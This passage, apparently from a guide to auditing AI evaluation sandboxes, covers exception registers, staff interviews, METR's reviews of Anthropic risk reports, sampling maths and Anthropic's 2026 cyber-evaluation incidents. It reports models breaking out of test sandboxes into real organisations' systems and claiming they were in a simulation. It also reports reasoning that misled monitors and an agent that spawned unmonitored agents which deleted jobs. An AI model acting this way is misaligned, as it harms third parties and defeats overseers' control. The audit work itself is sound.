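|---|---|---|
| Every such organisation has committed to the practices | A signed commitment from each organisation with access, dated before its testing resumed | An organisation in the access records with no signed commitment |
| In each cyber evaluation, the sandbox's only outside connection was to the model's own programming interface (API), unless Anthropic and the partner had arranged internet access | Network settings and connection logs for the whole evaluation | A successful connection to anywhere else |
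| The keys to that interface stayed outside the sandbox | The auditor's own search of the sandbox's files and settings | A working key inside |
| Someone verified this configuration before every evaluation | A check result for each evaluation, timed before it began | A missing result, or one timed after the start |
| The model under test first tried to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access | The transcript of the attempt, the supervisor's name and the network settings at the time | No transcript, or a successful escape with no repair before testing began |
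| The partner confirmed that each challenge was solvable | A record of a worked solution | A target that was offline during the evaluation |
| Every prompt set out the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions | The prompts stored with the run records | A prompt with no boundaries, or one that only describes the environment |
| A monitor followed every run, and any breach of scope ended the run and alerted a person | Monitoring records for every run, with the times of alerts and stops | A run with no monitoring record, or one that continued after a breach |

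The new design is much better than the old one. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The new practices add prompts, advance checks and live monitoring. One weak point is human review of alerts. In the same document, Anthropic reports that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings about training environments, which left flawed environments in use for longer. An auditor would therefore want a rule on who may dismiss an alert and what reasons they must record.

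Some of the wording is too vague to test. Partners must verify the configuration before every "evaluation", but an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, and a setting could change between the first and the last. Anthropic says the escape attempt should "ideally" take place inside a second sandbox, so a partner that uses only one sandbox has not broken the rule. "Close" supervision could mean that an engineer watches every command or is merely in the next room.

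The exception for internet access is looser still. When an evaluation needs it, Anthropic and the partner are to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. The published text does not set a threshold for "reliably", specify who decides, or rule out going ahead if the answer is no. These gaps matter because in another incident that summer, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

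The practices are also limited to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own sandboxes, agents or testing software. When Anthropic published them, it was still developing companion practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

On its own, the document is good evidence that these requirements existed on 31 August 2026. It provides only Anthropic's own claim that anyone follows them, and it is not evidence about earlier months. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

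### The exception register

The exception register lists each time someone had permission to depart from a rule. A useful entry identifies the sandbox, the rule, the reason, who requested and approved the exception, the start and end times, and any extra precautions. The register is the most informative document at this stage because it is the only one that records what happened when a rule interfered with someone's work.

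The auditor can check each entry in the exception register against other records. Suppose an engineer lifted the network block for two days in June. If the register has an entry for this, the auditor can check whether two other engineers approved it beforehand, whether the block was restored at the stated time, and whether a model was running while it was lifted. If there is no entry, she has found an unrecorded exception, which is more serious because there may be others.

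If engineers requested access to the same destination thirty times in six months, it probably belongs on the approved list, or the work belongs in a different kind of sandbox. An exception that its owner renews every month is, in practice, a permanent rule. Exception entries with no end date are worth checking first, since nobody may have remembered to close the connection.

An empty exceptions register can mean that everyone complied, or that people made exceptions without recording them. It can also mean that the policy is too loose to need exceptions, as when sandboxes must block the internet only "where practicable". The register alone can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to compare it with records that engineers create as they work, such as the change history of the network rules, requests to the infrastructure team, and logs of successful outbound connections. A single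 unexplained change rules out full compliance. If there are none, compliance is more likely, provided that the change history is complete.

Exceptions can go unrecorded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and the logging of flagged messages on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, in February. It later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. A register that lists only the exceptions people request would probably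 have omitted this one, and a sandbox's network rule could fail in the same way as these filters.

A long register is not a bad sign in itself. If the auditor treats every entry as a fault, staff will stop making entries, and she will lose her best source.

### Written commitments compared with practice

Researchers have compared what AI companies promise with what they do, but almost entirely from public information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onwards. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two authors independently scored each company on each one, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies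 scored zero on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which was the commitment closest to containment.

A zero in this study means that the assessment found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have withheld details of its security for good reason. High scores can also mislead. Many companies scored well on labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

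*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has similar limits but covers sandboxing directly. Its researchers looked for 45 items of public information on each of 30 agents and did not test the agents' behaviour. They found sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation documented for nine agents. The other 21 may have had sandboxes that were not publicly documented. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

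Other work examines only the text of companies' frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to establish what each commits its company to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist. The published figures therefore establish that companies often fail to show that they keep their commitments. Determining how often they break them would require access to internal records.

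Auditors need to review a provider's sandboxing policy because it gives them a standard to test the sandbox against. If an auditor opens a connection from inside a sandbox, she can't tell whether she has found a fault or a permitted route until she has seen the approved list. Similarly, without a written rule on lifting the network block, she could report that a sandbox had been open, but not that a control had failed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the related point that until the field agrees on audit procedures, regulators have no way to evaluate compliance and companies have no way to demonstrate it. An audit consisting only of policy review is still worth little, because a provider can write an excellent policy the week before the auditor arrives.

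## Interviewing control owners

Policies describe how a provider meant its sandboxes to work, while the people who use the sandboxes can tell the auditor what happened in practice, for example when a test kept failing close to a deadline. Interviews alone can't establish that a control worked, but they are often the quickest way to find out which records to examine.

### Whom to interview

The auditor can start with the control owner, who is responsible for the control and should be able to explain its purpose. If the owner doesn't know who can lift the sandbox's network block, the auditor has found a weakness. Security architects know why the sandbox is designed as it is and which risks they accepted. Evaluation engineers start the runs and change settings when something breaks. If an outside firm built the environment, its staff may be the only people who have looked at the network rules.

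The auditor also needs to talk to the research staff who run experiments in the sandboxes, since they often know more about workarounds than the control owner does. The owner mostly hears about requests that come through the approved procedure. Suppose a researcher needs a software package and approval takes two days. He may move the test to a less restricted machine, and if that works, he has some reason not to tell the owner. The owner's description may then match the control's design but not how people work.

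Users make mistakes too. A researcher may believe that a sandbox has no internet access because a download once failed, when in fact he had mistyped the address. His account is good evidence of what he did, but not of how the network is set up.

The auditor should choose the interviewees, for example from the records of who started runs and who changed network rules. If the provider chooses them, it will tend to send people who know the policy well and speak fluently about it. Someone who has since moved to another team may remember more about the period under audit and have less to defend.

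### Conducting the interview

The auditor reads the documents beforehand. Otherwise she will spend the interview learning what the policy requires and won't notice when an answer departs from it.

An auditor's most useful request is for a walkthrough of a recent case. She might pick the last evaluation that needed a new outbound connection and ask the engineer to show her, with the records open, who asked for the connection, who approved it, and how he knew that someone had closed it afterwards. If she asks a general question, he may just recite the rule ("we always get two approvals"), whereas a particular case has names and dates that she can check. She should pick the case herself, because one that the provider offers is likely to have gone well.

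The interviewer then asks what would have to go wrong for a sandbox to end up open. People find this easier to answer candidly than "does the control work?" because they don't have to criticise a colleague. An engineer who can't think of any way for the control to fail probably either doesn't know the system well or is being careful about what they say.

Interviewing people separately keeps their answers independent. In a group, a junior engineer is unlikely to contradict the head of infrastructure, so everyone may give the same answer. In separate interviews, the control owner may say that two engineers must approve every change, while an engineer says that a message in the team's chat channel is usually enough. The auditor then knows which approval records to request.

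After each interview, the auditor lists the factual claims, notes whether the person saw the event or heard about it, and writes down the record that would confirm or refute each claim. For example, if a control owner says "We closed it again on the 12th," she requests the network rule's change history from 10 to 14 June. If no such record exists, that is evidence of a gap in the provider's logging.

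The wording of a question can bias the answers. For example, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and relied heavily on the results to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. A heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

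Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. One never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. A sandbox auditor can make the same mistake by going back only to the people who reported problems. Some of those problems will seem less serious after the second conversation, and she won't learn whether the people who reported nothing had anything to add.

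### Questions and the records that corroborate the answers

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) contains interview questions for assessors of AI systems, matched to NIST's security controls. The guide comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation. One question is whether anyone connected to the environment can access external services such as the internet and, if so, which services and why. Others cover how plugins are isolated, the scope of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and whether the logs are sufficient to reconstruct an incident.

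Kressel and colleagues also give the expected answers, mostly as templates with blanks to fill in. In the template for outbound connections, the environment may connect to external networks only through managed interfaces with boundary protections. This answer largely restates the requirement, and an owner who hasn't looked at a sandbox in a year could give it. The questions below ask about particular events instead.

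| Subject | Question | Record that would corroborate the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound access | In the last sandbox you used, which outside systems could a program reach, and why? | The approved list, the live network rules and the connection log for that run |
| Outbound access | Which internal systems could it reach, and can any of those reach the internet? | The network rules of each internal system, and a connection attempt through it |
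| Outbound access | Before the last evaluation, how did you know that the block was on? | A check result with a time before the run began |
| Exceptions | When did someone last lift or loosen the block, and who agreed? | The rule's change history, set beside the exception register |
| Exceptions | What do you do when a job needs something the sandbox blocks and approval is slow? | Requests to the infrastructure team, and records of runs on other machines |
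| Past failures | When did a program or model last reach something it shouldn't have, or nearly do so? | Incident tickets, alerts and the transcript of the run |
| Past failures | Which containment alerts has someone dismissed, and for what reason? | The alert records, with the name of the person who closed each one |
| Past failures | If a model had got out in March, how would you reconstruct what it did? | The logs of a March run that the auditor picks, retrieved while she watches |

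Control owners often answer "never" when first asked about past failures. That answer is weak evidence unless the provider looks for incidents and records them, including those that caused no harm.

### Written answers and METR's assurance checklist

A written answer still counts as inquiry. It is usually more precise than a spoken one and harder to disown later. But several people may have edited it, perhaps including a lawyer, and the person who signs it often relies on what colleagues said. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to request a written representation that the provider has given them all the relevant information it knows of. This representation makes a senior person answerable for the claim, but it can't cover an open connection that nobody at the company knows about.

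METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a well-documented example of an outside reviewer using written answers. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that no training had silently reduced a relevant capability, and that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

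METR then asked for more detail on five matters:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective computing power between models;
- how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

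Anthropic initially told METR that training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign of bad faith. The first answer probably reflected what the company believed, and nobody had checked it until METR asked. METR could not directly verify the figures on computing power, however.

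Asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that its policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. This reply is narrower than the question, because an employee could have complained that a claim in the report was misleading without alleging that anyone had broken the policy. An auditor should compare each written answer with the question word by word and ask about anything the answer doesn't cover.

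METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. The method is sound, but one interview is very weak evidence for a whole company's answers. METR had separately asked Anthropic to make the checklist accessible to its employees so they could object to anything they knew to be wrong. The two requests conflict, because someone who has read the official answers can no longer give an independent one. An auditor who wants both should hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

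In its March 2026 review of a later model, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the private answers led it to drop some objections and downgrade others. Anthropic also disclosed problems in the correspondence, including that its scan for training environments that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of its environments. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

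Without such questions, a review depends on the company's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review "relatively lightweight". A later METR study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the better pattern for a sandbox audit. It combined employee interviews with internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

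A checklist for sandboxes could include the statements "we know of no outbound connection from an evaluation sandbox between January and June that was not on the approved list" and "we have told you about every containment incident and near miss in that period". Beside each statement, the provider should name the person who checked it and the record they used.

### Honest errors and shared assumptions

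Most wrong answers in a sandbox audit are probably honest mistakes. An engineer asked in September about a change he made in June may confuse it with another, or remember what he planned instead of what happened.

Interviews are especially poor at revealing an error that two organisations share. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's three incidents is an example. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its evaluation partner, knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review in July 2026. If an auditor had interviewed both in June and asked whether the environment was sealed, each could sincerely have said yes. Agreement between two independent companies would have looked like strong corroboration, even though both would have been wrong.

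Asking people what they do works better than asking what they believe. The auditor can ask each company who closes the connection, who checks that it is closed, and when that person last checked. If each company names the other, she has found a gap in responsibility. If both name the same engineer and he believes he closed the connection, more interviews won't establish whether it is closed, so someone has to test it.

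An interview is also limited by what the auditor knows. If an engineer says a sandbox has "no direct route" to the internet, a specialist will ask about indirect routes, but a generalist may write down "no internet access". The auditor can bring a network engineer who doesn't work for the provider. She can also ask the interviewee to draw the sandbox's network connections, then repeat his answer in her own words so he can correct it.

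### Coached answers and lies

A provider may reasonably remind staff of the policy before an audit, but prepared answers describe the policy rather than what staff actually do. Identical phrases from several people are a warning sign. Auditors can usually get an unrehearsed answer by asking interviewees to open the records for a case they didn't expect.

Auditors shouldn't rely on their ability to spot a liar. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

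Suppose an auditor with those success rates hears 100 answers, of which 10 are lies. She will suspect about 40 answers, about 35 of them true, and believe about half of the lies. Most of the experiments involved lies that mattered little to the people telling them, so the rates may differ in a real audit, but they don't support a note in the file that the control owner "seemed credible".

Interviewers make much more accurate judgments when they have evidence and ask about the facts before revealing it. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question mock suspects. Trainees who had learned this technique judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not.

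Before showing a control owner the change history, an auditor can borrow the technique by asking him when someone last lifted the network block. In an audit, though, a mismatch doesn't prove a lie, because an owner who has forgotten that the block was lifted in June will give the same answer as one who is hiding it. The auditor should show him the record and ask him to explain the mismatch before she draws a conclusion.

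### Protecting staff who speak

An engineer who describes a workaround may be admitting that he or his manager broke a rule. The auditor can make this less risky for him by arranging interviews privately, keeping managers and company lawyers out of the room, and talking to enough people that a finding doesn't point to one of them. Where she can, she cites the record that an interview led her to instead of the interview itself. She shouldn't promise anonymity that she can't deliver, because if only three people can change a network rule, their manager may guess who talked.

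Staff also need to know that they are allowed to answer. Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its 2026 incidents and says its employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with the option to extend. As of 23 November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed no report from the investigation. An auditor should get similar written permission from the provider and any contractor before the first interview.

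California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over those staff or the problem. It does not list outside auditors among these recipients, so the audit contract should forbid retaliation against anyone who speaks to the auditor.

The auditor also asks each person whether they or anyone they know of has raised a concern about containment, and what happened next, because the provider can only tell her about concerns that reached it.

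### A model's account of itself

After a containment failure, investigators may also question the model or read the reasoning it wrote during the run. Anthropic relied on such reasoning when it first diagnosed its own incidents. In July 2026, it reported that its models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' alignment.

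In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. The network misconfiguration still partly explains what the models did but no longer excuses it.

The new analysis focused on Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the model's run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

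Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged that it might be in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question said the reply was a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on, and in 56% of those cases it retreated to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated.

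The model's admissions of risk were also a poor guide to its conduct. In a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model targeted a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model often acknowledged the risk of harm when asked and went ahead anyway.

A model's account can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, partly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

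An auditor treats a model's explanation as another form of inquiry evidence. If an incident report states that the model "thought it was in a simulation", she asks for the transcript and the network log, and checks what evidence the model had when it acted. She also asks whether anyone reran the model from the same point with that evidence changed. When Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5, stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention that they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route.

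## Building a complete inventory and sampling from it by risk

An auditor who has read the policies and interviewed the staff knows only about the sandboxes that people thought to mention. Before she tests any of them, she needs the population, the complete set of items she wants to reach a conclusion about, because a sample can only represent the list it came from.

### Listing every sandbox

Most providers have a list of sandboxes, often one the infrastructure team keeps for its own purposes. The auditor asks for a version that covers the whole audit period and shows, for each sandbox, which models ran there, whether their safeguards were off, who operated it, what it could connect to, which credentials it held, when it was created and deleted, and where its logs went. Blank fields are useful too, because a sandbox with no identifiable owner has probably gone unchecked.

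For sandboxes that lasted only minutes, the auditor needs the records that the provider's software writes each time it creates one.

The auditor should also find out how the provider produced the list. An engineer usually runs a query, and a query for everything labelled "evaluation" misses any sandbox with a different label or none. Ideally, she should run the query herself, or watch the engineer run it and keep a copy of the exact wording.

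### Testing the list against other records

Financial auditors have the same problem with unpaid bills. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that an auditor can't find a company's unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. She has to sample from a source that would include the missing debts, such as the payments the company made in the following months.

The best sources for an inventory of sandboxes are records that people keep for reasons unrelated to security. Cloud bills, for example, include charges for sandboxes that engineers forgot to register.

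| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Accounts and machines that the provider pays for but did not list | Machines the provider owns, and sandboxes inside a shared account |
| Deployment records | Templates and machines that engineers created with the standard tools | Sandboxes that someone set up by hand |
| Job logs | Individual runs, with their times and environments | Runs that someone started outside the scheduling system |
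| Contractor invoices | Outside firms that tested models, and when they did so | Unpaid pilots and partners who test for free |
| Usage records for the model | Every account that called an unreleased model | Copies of the model running outside the main service |

The auditor traces each record back to the inventory. Suppose the cloud bills for January to June show 52 accounts, and the inventory places sandboxes in 31 of them. She needs an explanation for the other 21. Nineteen might belong to payroll, the website and other systems that never run models, which she can confirm by checking their contents. The last two might hold evaluations run by a team that joined through an acquisition and never adopted the company's tools.

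The auditor can also estimate how much of the inventory is missing. If she picks 100 sandboxes at random from the job logs and finds 95 of them in the inventory, the inventory probably omits about 5% of the sandboxes that appear in the job logs. The estimate doesn't cover sandboxes absent from both records, so she repeats the exercise with a source that misses different sandboxes.

Auditors should also compare totals. If the job logs show 2.1 million runs and the archive holds 2.06 million transcripts, 40,000 runs have no transcript. Those runs may share something, such as a crash or a setting that turned logging off, that could make them riskier than the rest.

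The cross-checks that the Cloud Security Alliance lists for AIS-13 are weaker than these. They include deployment files and training environment records, but most of the others are documents the provider writes about itself, such as interface specifications and architecture diagrams. Someone who forgot an environment in the diagram could easily have forgotten it in the inventory too. The list has no bills or invoices, although invoices are the most obvious way to find an evaluation that an outside firm ran.

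A provider's own monitoring is also a poor source for the inventory, since an unmonitored system won't appear in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's reading of the company's document, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. He gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. If the agents had done no visible damage, an auditor would have needed the cluster's own records to discover them.

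### Deciding what to count

The auditor has to decide what counts as one item in the population. For evaluation sandboxes, she can count environment templates, running sandboxes or evaluation runs, and the choice affects which faults she can find.

An environment template is a set of stored settings from which the provider creates sandboxes. A large provider might have a few hundred templates. A fault in a template passes to every sandbox created from it, so testing templates covers a lot of activity with little work. But a template doesn't show later changes to those sandboxes. For example, an engineer who lifts a network block for two days may change the live rule and leave the template alone.

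A running sandbox has the actual settings, including any that someone changed by hand. But the auditor can examine only the sandboxes that exist when she looks, so in September she can't inspect one that ran only in June.

Evaluation runs are closest to the harm, because a model can leave its sandbox only while it is running. Records of runs can also go back months. But there may be millions of runs, mostly from a few popular evaluations. If one template accounts for 300,000 of a million runs, about 18 of 60 randomly chosen runs will come from it. A template that engineers used for only 50 runs has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample.

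The wording of the criterion usually determines which items make up the population. If sandboxes must block outbound connections whenever a model is running, the items are runs. If two engineers must approve every change to the block, the items are changes. If staff must review every attempt to reach an unapproved destination within 24 hours, the items are attempts. An audit of all three criteria needs three populations, and the auditor has to test each for completeness.

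A sampling rate is also hard to interpret unless the provider states whether it samples whole runs or single calls to the model. Anthropic's monitors review 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. If a monitor sampled whole runs at that rate, each run would have a 0.2% chance of review. If it sampled single calls, a run with 1,000 calls would have an 86% chance of having at least one reviewed. But the reviewer would see only about two calls from that run and might not be able to tell what the model was doing.

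### Sample size when no failures are expected

For a control that should always work, auditors often start by setting a confidence level and a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate they could accept without changing their view of the control. They then choose a sample just large enough that finding no failures would indicate, at that confidence level, that the true failure rate is no higher than the tolerable rate.

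Suppose a control fails for 5% of items in a large population. One item chosen at random has a 95% chance of being sound. Two have a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of both being sound, and *n* items have a chance of 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants this number to be small, because it is the chance that she would see a clean sample even though the control was failing at the tolerable rate. For 95% confidence, it must be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives

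*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the auditor rounds the answer up.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Items to test, all of which must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures agree with the PCAOB's examples. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when she has other evidence too. It also accepts that a sample of 60 items with no failures can support a tolerable rate of 5%.

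The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is small. A sample of 59 runs is as informative about ten million runs as about ten thousand, provided that every run in the whole period had an equal chance of selection. The auditor should select the sample with a random number generator and record how she did it. If the provider picks the runs, the formula doesn't apply.

The calculation also assumes that nothing fails. With two or more failures in 60, the PCAOB says the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true failure rate above 5% is unacceptably high. Even one failure is too many for 95% confidence, because a control that fails 5% of the time would produce one failure or none in about 19% of samples of 60. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure should plan from the start to test 93 items.

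Missing records count against the provider. If the auditor picks a run whose network log the provider has deleted, under the PCAOB's standard she should ordinarily treat the run as a failure and consider why the log is missing. Replacing the run with another would bias the result, because the runs without logs may be the ones that went wrong.

The cause of a failure can matter more than the number of failures. An approval that someone forgot to record is probably an isolated lapse. But an open connection that came from a shared template is almost certainly present in every other sandbox built from that template, so the auditor can stop sampling and look for those sandboxes.

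### Controls that cannot have a tolerable rate

A tolerable rate suits routine controls, where one lapse does little harm and another control will probably catch it. Suppose the second approval is missing for 3% of changes to a list of permitted destinations. The provider should fix this, but most of those changes were probably harmless. The PCAOB similarly notes that a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper.

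The reasoning does not hold for the network block on a sandbox in which a capable model attempts cyberattacks with its safeguards off. One open connection may be enough for serious harm, even if every other sandbox stayed closed. With 400 templates, a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting up to 20 with an open route to the internet.

Lowering the rate makes the sample grow quickly. At a rate of zero, the formula divides by ln(1), which is zero, and has no answer. The auditor then has to check every item. Even in ordinary financial audits, the PCAOB says auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and sample only from the others. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the whole population would.

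### Ranking the sandboxes by risk

The auditor can't examine every sandbox with the same care, so she ranks them and spends most of her time on those where a failure would do the most damage. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests ranking by capability, access to data, interaction with external systems, plugin support, customisation options, access to fine-tuning, deployment environment and volume of use. For containment, she should add whether the model's safeguards were off and whether a contractor ran the sandbox. She should treat volume of use with some caution, because a sandbox that engineers use twice a year for the most dangerous tests would score low on it.

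Suppose a provider has 400 environment templates and the auditor rates 40 of them as high-risk. Two of those 40 are misconfigured and leave a connection open. The auditor doesn't know this and has time to test 25 templates.

If she draws the 25 at random from all 400, the first misconfigured template has a 375 in 400 chance of being left out, and if it is, the second has a 374 in 399 chance. The chance that she misses both is the product, 88%, so she catches at least one only 12% of the time. If she draws the 25 from the 40 high-risk templates instead, the chance of missing both is 15/40 × 14/39, or 13%, so she catches at least one 87% of the time.

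With a group this small, she may as well test every template. She would have to test 31 of the 40 for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two, and testing the other nine would cover both.

All of this assumes she ranked the templates correctly. The table gives the chance of catching at least one misconfigured template when the ranking is right, partly wrong or completely wrong. The table still assumes that the test always detects an open connection.

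| Templates tested | Both faults in the high-risk 40 | One in the 40, one in the other 360 | Both in the other 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 25 from all 400 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Random 25 from the high-risk 40 | 87% | 63% | 0% |
| All 40 high-risk | 100% | 100%, but misses the second | 0% |
| All 40, plus a random 25 from the other 360 | 100% | 100%, with a 7% chance of finding the second | 13% |

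If the ranking is completely wrong, a clean result from testing only the high-risk group is worthless. Adding a random sample from the other 360 templates partly fixes this. The sample will usually miss two isolated faults, but it is likely to reveal that the ranking as a whole doesn't work. If 36 of the 360 supposedly safe templates had open connections, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If the auditor finds even one, she should redo the ranking and test the lower-risk group much more heavily. She should also report the two groups' results separately, because a combined failure rate would describe neither group accurately.

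Risk rankings often go wrong because they rely on what people believe about a sandbox. A ranking by documented internet access would have put the environment behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents near the bottom, because both companies involved thought it was sealed. Anthropic also acknowledged that an evaluation containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. It is safer to rank environments by how much damage the model could do if the documentation were wrong. A hacking evaluation with safeguards off would then rank near the top, whatever its documented network settings.

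Anthropic samples by risk in its internal monitoring, which uses two monitors. According to ai.rud.is, one covers all the extended reasoning from common agent software and 5% of other extended reasoning that involves tools. The other covers 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. These rates differ so much that misclassifying a task could almost remove it from review. The post places that summer's cyber incidents in the 0.2% category, but that connection is the blogger's own.

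### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It told its evaluation partner and began contacting the organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

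Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected runs across three incidents. One incident involved four runs of the same evaluation, all of which affected the same organisation. The other two incidents involved one run each.

An ordinary audit sample would almost certainly have missed all of this. A random sample of 60 of the 141,006 runs had about a 0.26% chance of including any of the six that compromised three organisations. After finding no failures, the auditor could have correctly reported that the failure rate was probably below 5%, but a rate of 5% would mean about 7,050 affected runs.

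An auditor would have needed to sample about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. Even then, the chance of finding all three incidents would have been only about 13%, because two of them affected only one run each. When failures are this rare, reviewing every run is the only sensible approach.

But the 141,006 runs were only those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, not all the relevant runs. In a letter of 10 August, twenty-two members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had identified every unauthorised action, and on what basis it could assure them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or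 whether the three incidents were the only ones. An auditor would have started with the same questions, because a count of runs is hard to interpret without a description of the population.

A week later the company disclosed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July review had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for relevant material as they go. Anthropic chose this method because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR's planned investigation.

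When Anthropic scanned those transcripts, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The July announcement had dated the earliest incidents to April. This fourth incident brought the total to seven affected runs, all in evaluations that the same partner had built.

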